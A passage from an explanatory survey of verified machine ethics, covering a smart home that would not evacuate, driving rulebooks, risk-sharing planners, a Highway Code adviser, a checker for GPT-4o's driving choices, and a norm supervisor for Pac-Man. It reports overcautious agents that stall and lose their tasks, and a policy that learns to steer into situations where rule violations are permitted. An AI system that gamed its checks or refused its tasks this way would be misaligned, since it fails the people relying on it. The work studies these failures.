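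The property is fairly weak. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an evacuation an hour later would satisfy it. An attempt in which nobody gets out would also satisfy it. Dennis and colleagues report proving no other property of the home. They show that rebuilding the ethical model takes polynomial time, but give no running time or number of states for the proof, so it is hard to judge how many contexts the method could handle.

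### The home that would not evacuate

*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides by Dennis from the same year, raises an obvious objection. In theory, stakeholders (the people a system affects) can read its values and sign them off, "so what is there to prove?" Dennis and Fisher answered in 2024 by citing a fault from their own work on Juno, in which the smart home's rules forbade an evacuation.

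This version of the home used the principle of double effect. There is a fire and it is dark, and people can leave only if they can see, so the right plan is to turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. Dennis and Fisher gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, for the electricity. The model contains this chain of causes:

lights on → people can see → people leave the house → people are safe

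The principle forbids using anything bad as a means to something good. Having the lights on is slightly bad and is a means to getting people out, so HERA ruled out the evacuation, even though the benefit was ten times the harm. The principle would also prevent the home from ever turning on a light so that someone could read.

Dennis, Fisher and their two co-authors on the 2021 paper could not agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that the lights themselves are neutral and the electricity use is a side effect. This repair is sensible, but it works by redescribing the case, and someone might excuse pushing the man off the footbridge in the same way.

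The repair is also not quite enough for the printed model. The principle requires at least one intended consequence to be good, but the model lists only two, that the lights are on and that people leave the house, and neither has a positive value. Safety, the purpose of the evacuation, is missing from the list. The printed model is simplified, so the program may not have had this fault. The version in Dennis's slides has a different fault. It gives leaving the house a value of −1, which makes leaving a bad means to safety and rules out an evacuation even in daylight. The fire context in the 2021 case study would correct that value but would not fix the problem with the lights.

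Few stakeholders would object to any of these values, since everyone wants people to get out and a small penalty for using electricity is reasonable. The problem comes from how the theory combines the values. Someone who approves them one at a time is unlikely to notice it, and Dennis and Fisher missed it themselves.

### Which properties to prove

Dennis and Fisher describe two categories of property, that the program applies its rules correctly and that it has the right rules. Both mattered for Ethan's reversed ranks. Proofs that a program applies its rules correctly usually show that it always chooses the least unethical option, as most of those about Ethan and the Bristol robots do. The home that would not evacuate could pass such a test, because it applied the principle of double effect correctly.

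Properties about the rules themselves describe scenarios, which can be as broad as "in a fire, always evacuate, by day or night" or as narrow as a single test case.

The two categories roughly match the older engineering distinction between verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which is checking whether the specification expresses what people meant. Model checkers are normally used for verification, but with scenarios they can also help with validation.

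The list of categories is still changing. Dennis's 2021 slides had a separate group for overriding safety concerns and legal constraints. In a 2025 talk, Dennis added "other formal properties", with fanaticism as the example. A reasoner that is unsure which moral theory is right may weigh several by their probability of being true. It is fanatical if a very unlikely theory can still determine its decisions because that theory assigns enormous value to some outcome. Engineers could test for fanaticism without agreeing on the right answer to any particular case.

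Scenarios need an agreed answer, which dilemmas often lack. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, argue that research has concentrated too much on dilemmas, when many people mainly want to know whether a machine has basic moral competence, for example whether a household robot would interrupt its task to stop a child falling down the stairs. Hardly anyone disputes the answer, so cases like this make good scenarios for proofs. For harder cases, they suggest that a benchmark should accept a range of outcomes and perhaps assess the system's reasons.

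### The case for better elicitation

One could reply that the home's designers simply needed a better way to get rules from people. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, make the most detailed case for this. In their process, users, lawyers, ethicists, regulators and engineers turn broad principles into rules in a small formal language, and software then looks for faults in the rules. Their example is a care robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Two of its rules are:

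- If the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- If the person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, do not call for four minutes.

The software finds that these rules can conflict. If the person falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call within two minutes but may not call for another three. A second tool finds that the robot can never call for someone who is unconscious after a fall, because they cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues correct the rule so that the ban lasts one minute and applies only if the person is responsive. The robot must therefore now be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the person answers.

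The tools can find these serious faults from the rules alone. But the correction has a drawback that the tools do not report. A conscious person who refuses help now has that refusal respected for one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the conflict and kept the four minutes. Both versions are consistent, so people have to choose between them.

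The corrected rule is also easy to misstate. Later in the paper, Calinescu and colleagues say it prevents the call unless the person assents or something more urgent applies, such as a smoke alarm. This describes the old rule, which leaves an unconscious person without help. A stakeholder who approved this description would be approving the fault that the software had found.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that stakeholders can use to write such rules and check them for five kinds of fault, including conflicts, redundant rules and rules that are too restrictive. The paper reports a preliminary study with eight stakeholders. The check for restrictive rules compares the rules with a list of things the system must still be able to do. It could have caught the fault in the home example if someone had put "evacuate in the dark" on the list, but adding that entry amounts to writing one of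 Dennis and Fisher's scenarios. Both sides want formal checks on the rules that people supply, so they are closer than they first appear.

Dennis and Fisher reply that rigorous elicitation is not always possible, because a system may have to learn its users' values after deployment. If it stores what it learns as explicit rules, it could check them against standard scenarios each time they change and warn someone if the rules fail. This is a good reason to keep checking, but their example gives a stronger one. The designers had the right values and still got the wrong behaviour, so asking people more carefully about their values would not have helped.

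### Values that change or conflict

In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that designers cannot fully elicit ethical preferences in advance. In their example of an environmental monitoring drone, aviation law sets fixed limits, but how far the drone may disturb animals or intrude on nearby residents can depend on the season and local opinion. They want the drone to learn these preferences and negotiate between them while it operates, within those limits.

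Engineers could still prove before deployment that the drone never breaks aviation law, whatever it learns. Juno's proof covers any sequence of contexts, and a similar proof could also allow the preferences to vary. It would not show that the drone balances the interests of residents and wildlife fairly. Autili and colleagues leave the methods for this to future research, and Calinescu and colleagues also list changing norms after deployment as an open problem.

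Stakeholders may also disagree from the start. *fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) describes a system for healthcare decisions and validates it against several viewpoints instead of one agreed standard. Each viewpoint includes a set of expected actions and a ranking of ethical principles. The system passes if, in every case, its decision is close enough to at least one viewpoint.

This avoids treating reasonable disagreement as an error, but the test is lenient. A system could side with the patient in one case and the hospital in the next, and pass even if neither would accept its decisions as a whole. Adding another viewpoint can only make the test easier. A stricter test would require the same viewpoint to accept every decision, or would add a few scenarios, such as the fire, on which all the viewpoints must agree.

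In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) instead make the disagreement visible. Their program ranks actions much as Ethan does, with some hard constraints added, and an institution can change the priorities without changing the program. If two actions break the same number of rules at every priority level, the program reports that its rules do not settle the matter. People can then add a rule or make the choice themselves. Drechsler and Plump say that a proof about such a program holds only for the chosen rules and model of the world, and does not show that the ethics are correct.

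Someone still has to choose the rules. Dantas and colleagues call this a form of power, because whoever writes the specification decides what the system may do. In the ethics statement of their 2021 paper, Dennis and colleagues ask who is consulted and, "more importantly", who is left out. In their case study, the system adopts a parent's wish to watch television or wrap presents as its goal. The model accounts for how an action can help or harm the children, but none of the goals described is theirs.

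## Driving trajectories ranked by a rulebook

Ethan's annotations record which rules a plan might break, but not how badly. Severity matters constantly in driving, because a car can pass a cyclist with a metre or a centimetre to spare, and exceed the speed limit for two seconds or an hour. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, took such differences into account. A rulebook ranks the many trajectories (paths with a speed at every point) that the car's planner considers.

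Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives a trajectory x a violation score r(x). A score of 0 means the trajectory fully complies, and higher scores mean worse violations. For a speed limit, the score might be the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed. Censi and colleagues advise against a score that only records whether the car broke the limit, because a car that had to speed up briefly to avoid an accident would get the same score whether or not it slowed down again afterwards. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes even when it cannot avoid the impact.

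Like Ethan's ethical policy, a rulebook has no hard constraints.

### Comparing three trajectories

The rules have an order of priority, but it may be partial, meaning that it can leave open which of two rules matters more. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x does worse, it does better on a more important rule. Trajectory x is better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x.

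Suppose a parked van partly blocks a car's lane. The rulebook has three rules: avoid collisions, keep one metre away from obstacles, and stay in lane. Avoiding collisions has priority over the other two, and nobody has decided which of those two matters more.

| Trajectory | Collision energy (kJ) | Missing clearance (m) | Distance over the line (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
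| Pull out | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Brake too late | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |

Squeezing past is better than braking too late, because it scores lower on two rules and the same on the third. Pulling out is also better than braking too late. It does worse on lane keeping but better on collisions, which have priority.

The rulebook cannot rank squeezing past against pulling out. Squeezing past does worse on clearance, and only doing better on a higher rule could make up for that. The only higher rule is the collision rule, where the two tie. Pulling out does worse on lane keeping, and the tie on the collision rule cannot make up for that either. Adding a rule about journey time at the bottom of the order would not help, since doing better on a lower rule never makes up for violating a higher one.

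The scores also distinguish between trajectories that would have identical annotations. A trajectory that squeezes past only 0.2 metres short of the required clearance would rank above the first way of squeezing past, although both break the same rule.

### When the order leaves a choice open

Censi and colleagues regard the gaps in the priority order as an advantage. A regulator can settle the few priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers, who add priorities until the order is complete. The car squeezes past the van if lane keeping comes first and pulls out if clearance does. A manufacturer can also give the two rules equal rank and combine them into a weighted sum, where the lower total is better. With equal weights, the car squeezes past, because that totals 0.6 and pulling out totals 0.9. If clearance counts double, squeezing past totals 1.2, so the car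 pulls out.

Censi and colleagues proved that none of these steps reverses a ranking already in the rulebook. Adding a new rule doesn't either, as long as it goes at the bottom of the order. Their production software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Many of those would belong in the middle of the order, so adding them could change earlier rankings, and engineers would have to check those rankings again.

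Until someone completes the order, two cars with the same rulebook may treat the van differently, and both will comply. The gaps also make programming errors easier. Pulling out is unranked against both ways of squeezing past, yet the 0.2-metre squeeze is better than the 0.6-metre one, so a program can't treat unranked trajectories as tied. Suppose a program goes through the list, keeping one trajectory at a time and replacing it with the next unless the one it has is better. It could replace the 0.2-metre squeeze with pulling out, then replace pulling out with the 0.6-metre squeeze, and finish with a worse trajectory than it started with. A correct program first discards every trajectory that another beats, then chooses among the rest.

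The priority order of the rules also has ethical consequences. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, the planner received false input that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards the car. One was in the car's lane, on the wrong side of the road, and the other was in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and could not stop in time. With a single collision rule, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because this gave it more distance to brake and so a slower impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault had priority over avoiding collisions caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side.

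Many people would accept the second choice here. But under a strict priority, the car would also choose a fatal crash caused by someone else over a scrape for which it was to blame. Censi and colleagues say that priorities involving safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

### Comparing the ranking with human judgement

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested whether a rulebook ranks driving as people do. They simulated several ways of driving through each of 92 traffic scenes and showed people pairs of videos of the same scene. The 65 participants, who all had more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, compared 1,682 pairs and chose the more reasonable driving in each. Each pair received about 24 votes on average, which the researchers combined into one overall preference.

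Experts had written and ordered the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing the data. Helou and colleagues compared the rulebook with statistical models trained on the participants' choices, using the same violation scores.

| Method | Agreement with the overall preference |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, on pairs it could rank | 78.9% |
| Rulebook, with a small decision tree for the other pairs | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
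| Random forest | 82.3% |
| Median participant | 84.1% |

The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked, about 7 per cent. In most of these, the choice was between driving too close to a vehicle on the left and driving too close to one on the right, and the rulebook gave neither rule priority.

The random forest agreed with people more often, but its mistakes could be worse. In one pair of trajectories, the car hit a pedestrian in one and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 participants, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that collision as better, because protecting pedestrians was its first priority. The random forest and the logistic regression both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. An agreement rate counts this error the same as a misjudged lane change.

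The rulebook's strict priorities also caused errors. In one trajectory of another pair, the car drove far too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the other it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook gave priority to staying on the correct side, so it ranked the first trajectory higher, but all 14 participants preferred the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-priority rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data.

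Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tested a newer rulebook on the same data and reached 80.9 per cent agreement. The test used 15 of the rulebook's 19 rules, because limitations of the data ruled out the four about progress and comfort. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people. Those differences explain some of it, but the earlier results suggest that they leave much of it unexplained. When more than nine in ten participants agreed about a pair, Helou and colleagues' rulebook, with the decision tree, still chose the other trajectory about 13 per cent of the time, which is roughly 100 pairs, or about a quarter of all its errors.

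Some of the errors come from how engineers define the rules. Chang and colleagues' rule about the correct side of the road covers the whole body of the car. When they changed it to cover only the car's centre, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by two percentage points. When they changed how they decided whether a vehicle was ahead or to one side, only 23 preferences changed, but the deciding rule changed in 251 cases. An explanation based on the deciding rule would therefore have changed much more often than the choice.

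The right priorities also depend on the situation. In one scene, several pedestrians walk close to the car. Under the standard rulebook, the car should swerve to keep its distance, but most participants wanted it to continue predictably because the pedestrians had caused the problem. When Chang and colleagues chose the best priorities for each scene separately, agreement rose to 86 per cent. They tested these priorities on the same judgements they had used to choose them, so agreement would probably be lower in new scenes.

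These experiments test whether a rulebook matches popular opinion about simulated driving. A match is useful evidence that the rulebook's priorities are right, but it is not proof. The videos in Helou and colleagues' study did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, and the scenes had no bicycles, traffic lights or bad weather.

### Adding up risks to different people

A rulebook can minimize the harm from a collision, but the examples so far do not consider how likely the collision is or how the danger is shared. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate a risk for every road user on every trajectory:

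risk = probability of a collision × estimated harm

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm, a number between 0 and 1, depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, and on whether the person is in a vehicle or unprotected, but not on age or gender.

The planner first sorts trajectories into four levels of validity. One requirement for the top level is that the risk stays below a set maximum. The planner considers only the highest level that contains any trajectories, so it always has at least one to choose from, and it can stay behind a cyclist if that is safer than overtaking. Within that level, it picks the trajectory with the lowest total cost. This cost includes risk, comfort and progress for valid trajectories, but only risk for the others.

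The cost of risk combines four principles:

- Keep the average risk low.
- Keep the differences between people's risks small.
- Keep the worst possible harm low, however unlikely it is.
- Give less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger.

Such a sum can avoid the rulebook's problem with strict priorities, because a tiny increase in one term cannot outweigh a large decrease in another. But it can accept harm that helps nobody. Suppose a trajectory gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.05. The average is 0.03 and the difference is 0.04, so with equal weights these two principles contribute 0.07. A second trajectory gives both people a risk of 0.05, so the average is 0.05, the difference is 0, and the total is 0.05. If the other terms are the same, the planner chooses the second trajectory, which is worse for the passenger and no better for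 the cyclist.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A rulebook that scored each person's risk under a separate rule would never rank the second trajectory above the first, because the second does worse on one rule and better on none. Giving equality a smaller weight would reduce the problem, and with two people the problem disappears once equality has less than half the weight of the average.

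The first principle divides everyone's risk by the number of road users, but the published formula for the responsibility discount does not. If a planner used this formula as published with ten road users, anyone more than 10 per cent responsible would have a negative weight in this part of the sum, so endangering them would lower the cost. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their algorithm never endangers people to lower the cost, so the formula probably just omits the division. An error like this in the program would be hard to notice, because the planner would still produce plausible trajectories most of the time.

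They compared the ethical planner, with equal weights, against a selfish planner that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Each drove through 2,000 simulated scenes. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner's risks to its own car were similar to the selfish planner's. Its risks to others were significantly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars, because a collision would hurt them more.

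The accidents gave weaker evidence. The ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to people outside the car, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They did not test the responsibility principle because the other simulated road users did not react to the car. They leave society to decide the weights and the maximum risk.

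### An adviser on the Highway Code

Both methods assume that the traffic rules have already been turned into scores. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) instead built a separate program, RoTRA, that identifies which rules currently apply to a car. They went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand, left out those that do not concern self-driving cars, and split others into parts, ending up with 313 rules in the logic programming language Prolog.

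The car sends RoTRA its beliefs, its intentions and whether there is an emergency. RoTRA finds every rule whose conditions this information satisfies and returns the actions those rules prescribe. It labels each action "must" if the law requires it and "should" if the Code only recommends it. For example, if a car has left its fog lights on after the fog has cleared, the returned actions include turning them off, labelled "must". One query about a red traffic light took about a millisecond.

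RoTRA does not choose the car's actions or check whether its recommendations conflict. It also does not represent the Highway Code's implicit order, in which a police officer's signals override temporary signs, which override permanent ones. A rulebook could supply that order, and the "must" and "should" labels could help set the priorities.

Collenette and colleagues tested two simulated cars on a grid. One followed all the advice, and the other, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" rules. Both obeyed traffic lights, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane after overtaking and cut in front of oncoming traffic when turning right. So a checker that enforced only the legal requirements would have approved some inconsiderate driving. The Code legally requires drivers to be considerate, but Collenette and colleagues did not try to define "considerate" for a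 machine. They suggest that following the specific "should" rules often achieves much the same result.

Engineers could prove that a car never ignores a "must", and an inspector could compare the car's behaviour with RoTRA's advice without seeing the manufacturer's code. Both checks would depend on what the car reports. If it fails to detect fog, RoTRA's advice will not include turning on the headlights. A manufacturer could also make the car report false beliefs, and Collenette and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a reason not to assume honesty.

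### Checking learned drivers

Chang and colleagues tested a learned driving policy in 227 simulated scenes, using software that searched for conditions in which it would fail. Depending on the type of scene, the policy violated at least one of the 19 rules in 93 to 98 per cent of runs, and a conventional planner did so in 77 to 99 per cent. Ordinary driving would produce fewer violations, and some of these rules concern only comfort or keeping to the centre of the lane. Still, a checker that treated all 19 as hard constraints would have rejected almost all of the learned policy's runs.

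*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) checks a language model's driving decisions against a short list of hard constraints. The model chooses from up to 12 combinations of speed and lane, such as "decelerate and stay in lane", and returns its top three in order. The program translates each choice into temporal logic and can add three German traffic rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit.

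For the first rule, the law says that a driver must be able to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The program turns this into a minimum gap:

gap = v² / 2a − w² / 2b + vt

Here v and w are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, a and b are their maximum braking rates, and t is the car's reaction time. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, the car can brake at 6 m/s², the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.4 seconds. The gap must then be 33.3 − 25 + 8 = 16.3 metres.

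The program then works out which positions and speeds the car could reach at each moment without breaking a rule or entering space that another vehicle might occupy. If there are none at any one moment, it rejects the decision and tries the next. If it rejects all three, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre, usually hard braking.

In one example, a user had told GPT-4o to drive faster as the car approached a junction. The program rejected the model's first two choices, both moves into the right-hand lane, because they led to a collision. The third, slowing down in lane, was safe but failed once the program added the traffic rules. These required the car to keep a safe distance and avoid braking abruptly, but it was already going too fast to do both, so the program triggered an emergency stop. A rulebook would have given one rule priority and kept the third choice available.

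The program intervened more often when it checked traffic rules. In tests without those rules on 800 recorded urban scenes, the model's first choice was safe in 74 to 92 per cent of cases, with the lowest rate for moving right and the highest for slowing down. At least one of its three choices was safe in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. In a motorway simulation, the fail-safe manoeuvre replaced the model's choices in 4 to 8 per cent of time steps without the traffic rules and 25 to 27 per cent with them. On the least crowded road, adding the rules shortened the distance travelled from about 114 metres to 86. Much of the extra braking happened because the simulation often started the car too close to the one ahead.

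The guarantee also depended on predictions about other vehicles. When the program allowed for every movement they could physically make, no run ended in a collision. When it used only their most likely movements, one run in 30 on the most crowded road ended in a collision, even with the traffic rules.

Checking a decision took an average of 0.03 seconds, while GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer. The checker could test all 12 combinations faster than GPT-4o could suggest three. Since the checker could find the safe options by itself, GPT-4o contributed only a preference among them.

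Other systems try to avoid emergency stops. *Mosaic* (2026) verifies trajectories from a learned planner and a rule-based one, and stops the car only if neither passes. The emergency stop does not have to pass verification, so its safety needs a separate argument. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) instead repair the part of a trajectory that breaks a rule, so the car doesn't have to plan a new one from scratch. They report tests on real roads and in simulators in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*.

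*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) also ranks trajectories. A learned policy generates several, and the method adjusts each one to reduce its violations. It then goes through the rules in order of priority, at each rule keeping the trajectories that score within a margin of the best remaining one. The margin can prevent the problem Helou and colleagues found with strict priorities, where a tiny difference on an important rule settles the choice. Because the best-scoring trajectory at each rule always stays in, the method selects one even if all of them are dangerous, so a car would need a separate rule for when to stop.

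All these checks cover only a limited time ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck shortly before a no-overtaking sign. Every trajectory the car considers may comply until the sign comes within range, but by then the car has no room to finish overtaking or drop back. The paper's planner therefore learns to anticipate violations beyond its immediate horizon, and uses a rulebook to decide which rule to break when it cannot obey them all.

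## A game-playing agent supervised by a norm reasoner

Ethan, the Bristol robots and the driving systems all compare options that extend some way into the future. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may offer nothing of the kind. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. A common method, Q-learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The learned policy is then simply

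π(s) = the available action a with the highest Q(s, a).

The agent takes that action, observes the new state and chooses again. It compresses its expectations about the future into one number per action, so a checker can judge only the next action.

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) presents a supervisor that works out which actions comply with a set of norms (rules about what the agent must, may or must not do) and lets a policy learned by reinforcement learning choose among those. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man and extended the tests in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022).

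### Vegan Pac-Man

Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells and has to eat 97 food pellets, worth 10 points each. He loses a point with every move and gains 500 for clearing the maze. Two ghosts move at random and kill Pac-Man on contact. If Pac-Man eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts become scared for a while, and he can then eat them for 200 points each.

The main norm, called "vegan", forbids Pac-Man to eat ghosts. A "vegetarian" version protects only the blue ghost. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that the game leaves little room for meaningful ethical norms. But the vegan norm conflicts directly with the game's rewards, so it is a fair test of whether the supervisor can restrain a policy that has learned to eat ghosts.

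### From positions to duties

The supervisor uses a deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission. O(p) means p is obligatory, and O(¬p) means p is forbidden. The logic is also defeasible, so an exception or a stronger rule can override a conclusion. The theorem prover derives a duty only if a rule supports it and a stronger rule overrides each applicable rule against it.

The vegan norm does not mention directions, but Pac-Man can only go north, south, east or west, or stop. The supervisor therefore needs rules about which moves count as eating a ghost. Before each move, it receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves. It turns these into logical facts and generates rules such as:

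ghost_scared, ghost_in_range_north, O(¬eat_ghost) ⇒ O(¬north)

A ghost is in range to the north if it is at most one cell away from the cell north of Pac-Man. The ghost moves too, so the supervisor treats any move that could end in eating it as a violation. (The 2022 paper says exactly one cell away, which would leave out a ghost standing in the target cell itself. The 2021 wording avoids this.)

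Suppose a scared ghost is two cells north of Pac-Man. Moving north would put Pac-Man next to the ghost, so the prover derives O(¬north) and the supervisor removes that move. The policy then picks the remaining move with the highest value. Neufeld and colleagues proved that this filtering procedure returns either only compliant actions or an empty list.

Because the norms are separate from the policy, changing them requires no retraining. To make Pac-Man vegetarian, the group deleted the rule that protected the orange ghost.

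### When every move breaks a norm

The list is empty if, for example, Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each available move, it assumes that the move is obligatory and counts the rules that apply and the rules that this assumption defeats:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

The supervisor keeps the moves with the highest score, and the policy chooses among them. Every rule counts the same, so the score, unlike Ethan's ranking, cannot show that one violation is worse than another. The score also depends on how someone wrote the norms, since splitting one prohibition into two rules could double its weight. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, rebuilt the supervisor in answer set programming, a form of logic programming that lets engineers attach a separate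 penalty to each norm.

Norms may also specify what to do after a violation. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must do so while standing still. They applied it to a situation from their logs, with one scared ghost directly to the east and another round the corner to the north-west. Pac-Man could go east, go west or stop, and any of these could lead to him eating a ghost. With the new rule, the supervisor recommended only stopping.

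Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it is one of the group's reasons for using deontic logic instead of temporal logic. The temporal formula □ ¬eat_ghost becomes false once Pac-Man eats a ghost, and it does not specify what he should do after that.

### What the supervisor changed

The group ran 1,000 games in each condition. The "hungry" policy had learned to eat scared ghosts, while the "safe" policy could not tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and had learned to avoid both.

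| Policy | Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| Safe | Vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |
| Hungry | None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Hungry | Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Hungry | Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 blue, 0.79 orange |

With the hungry policy, the supervisor reduced the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43 and hardly affected the number of games won. The average score fell by about 400 points, mostly because the agent ate fewer ghosts. In the 2021 paper, the same combination of policy and supervisor ate no ghosts in 100 games, and the group reported full compliance. The 2021 policies had less training, so the tests are not quite comparable, but 100 games was clearly too few to rule out violations.

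Deriving the conclusions took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. In the rare cases where the supervisor had to find a lesser evil, it took 45.6 milliseconds on average. These delays hardly matter in Pac-Man, but the rule set rarely exceeded 50 rules, and Neufeld and colleagues expect difficulties in applications that must process large amounts of data very quickly. They did not publish how long a whole game took with and without the supervisor.

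One violation in an early vegetarian test had a different cause. Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same time. The game made the ghost scared before it determined who ate whom, so Pac-Man ate the ghost. No rule forbade the move, because the ghost was not scared when Pac-Man chose it. The supervisor reasoned correctly from an incomplete definition of eating, as Ethan would if an annotation were missing.

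### Permitted moves that lead into a trap

The supervisor's main weakness is that it checks only the next move. It lets Pac-Man enter a dead end as long as no scared ghost is nearby. If a scared ghost then follows him in, every move, including stopping, may break the norm. The robot on the five-by-five grid had the same problem because it simulated only one action ahead.

Neufeld and colleagues argue that vegan Pac-Man lacks a compliant move only when he is caught between two ghosts or in a dead end with one. Their proof assumes that each ghost blocks one direction. But in an open area, a ghost diagonal to Pac-Man is next to two of the cells he could enter, so the proof seems to require a maze made entirely of corridors.

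They also tried adding norms to keep Pac-Man out of situations where it could eat ghosts. Pac-Man can only eat scared ghosts, and ghosts only become scared if Pac-Man eats a power pellet, so a "cautious" version forbade eating power pellets. Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 1,000 games but won only 13.9 per cent of them. An "over-cautious" version barred Pac-Man from the regions around the power pellets. These regions also contained ordinary food, so Pac-Man lost every game.

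Cautious Pac-Man could in principle have won without the power pellets, but the policy had not learned that they were forbidden. When the supervisor removed the move towards a pellet, the policy's second choice was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man then stood still until the situation changed or a ghost caught it. The ban also created four more places where the ghosts could trap Pac-Man.

*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026), a more recent system with a similar problem, extended the supervisor to also explain why it allowed one action and not another. It was tested on a simulated taxi that must deliver its passenger but head for safety in a hurricane. Violations of the taxi's four duties fell from about 20 per run to about 14, but the share of passengers delivered fell from 98 to 55 per cent. The taxi sometimes waited in a safe place until time ran out.

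In an experiment with permissions, Neufeld and colleagues let Pac-Man eat any ghost for the rest of the game once it had broken the vegan norm. In 1,000 games, it broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, more than twice as many as under the plain vegan norm. The group thinks the extra rewards affected learning, so that Pac-Man ended up more often in situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. The supervisor can therefore be right at every step while the policy learns to favour situations in which the supervisor has to allow a violation. The group suggests withholding the rewards that result from a violation.

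### Shields computed in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, had already proposed a filter that takes later consequences into account. Software builds this filter, called a shield, before the agent starts, using a rule written in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. Working backwards, the software marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state in which each available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. While the agent runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

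A shield for Pac-Man would therefore stop him from entering a dead end that a scared ghost could then close off. According to *Follow the STARs* (2025), a shield should also interfere as little as possible, intervening only when the system would otherwise be certain to break the formula eventually.

The shield needs a model of which actions are dangerous in which states. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside but argue that it is unavoidable if the permitted actions depend on the situation. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If ghosts in the model turn scared only after a collision, the shield too will fail to prevent the accident on the power pellet.

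An absolute guarantee may also restrict the agent heavily. Although the ghosts move at random, a shield that must never fail has to allow for their worst possible moves, so it would probably block many of the power pellets, as the cautious norms did. A policy trained with the shield in place could adapt to this, and shielding even improved learning in most of the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues. If the starting state is marked, however, no shield exists, and the agent still needs a way to choose a lesser evil.

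Neufeld and colleagues preferred their supervisor partly because it reads the current norms before every move, whereas a precomputed shield must be rebuilt when the norms change.

### Training with the norms

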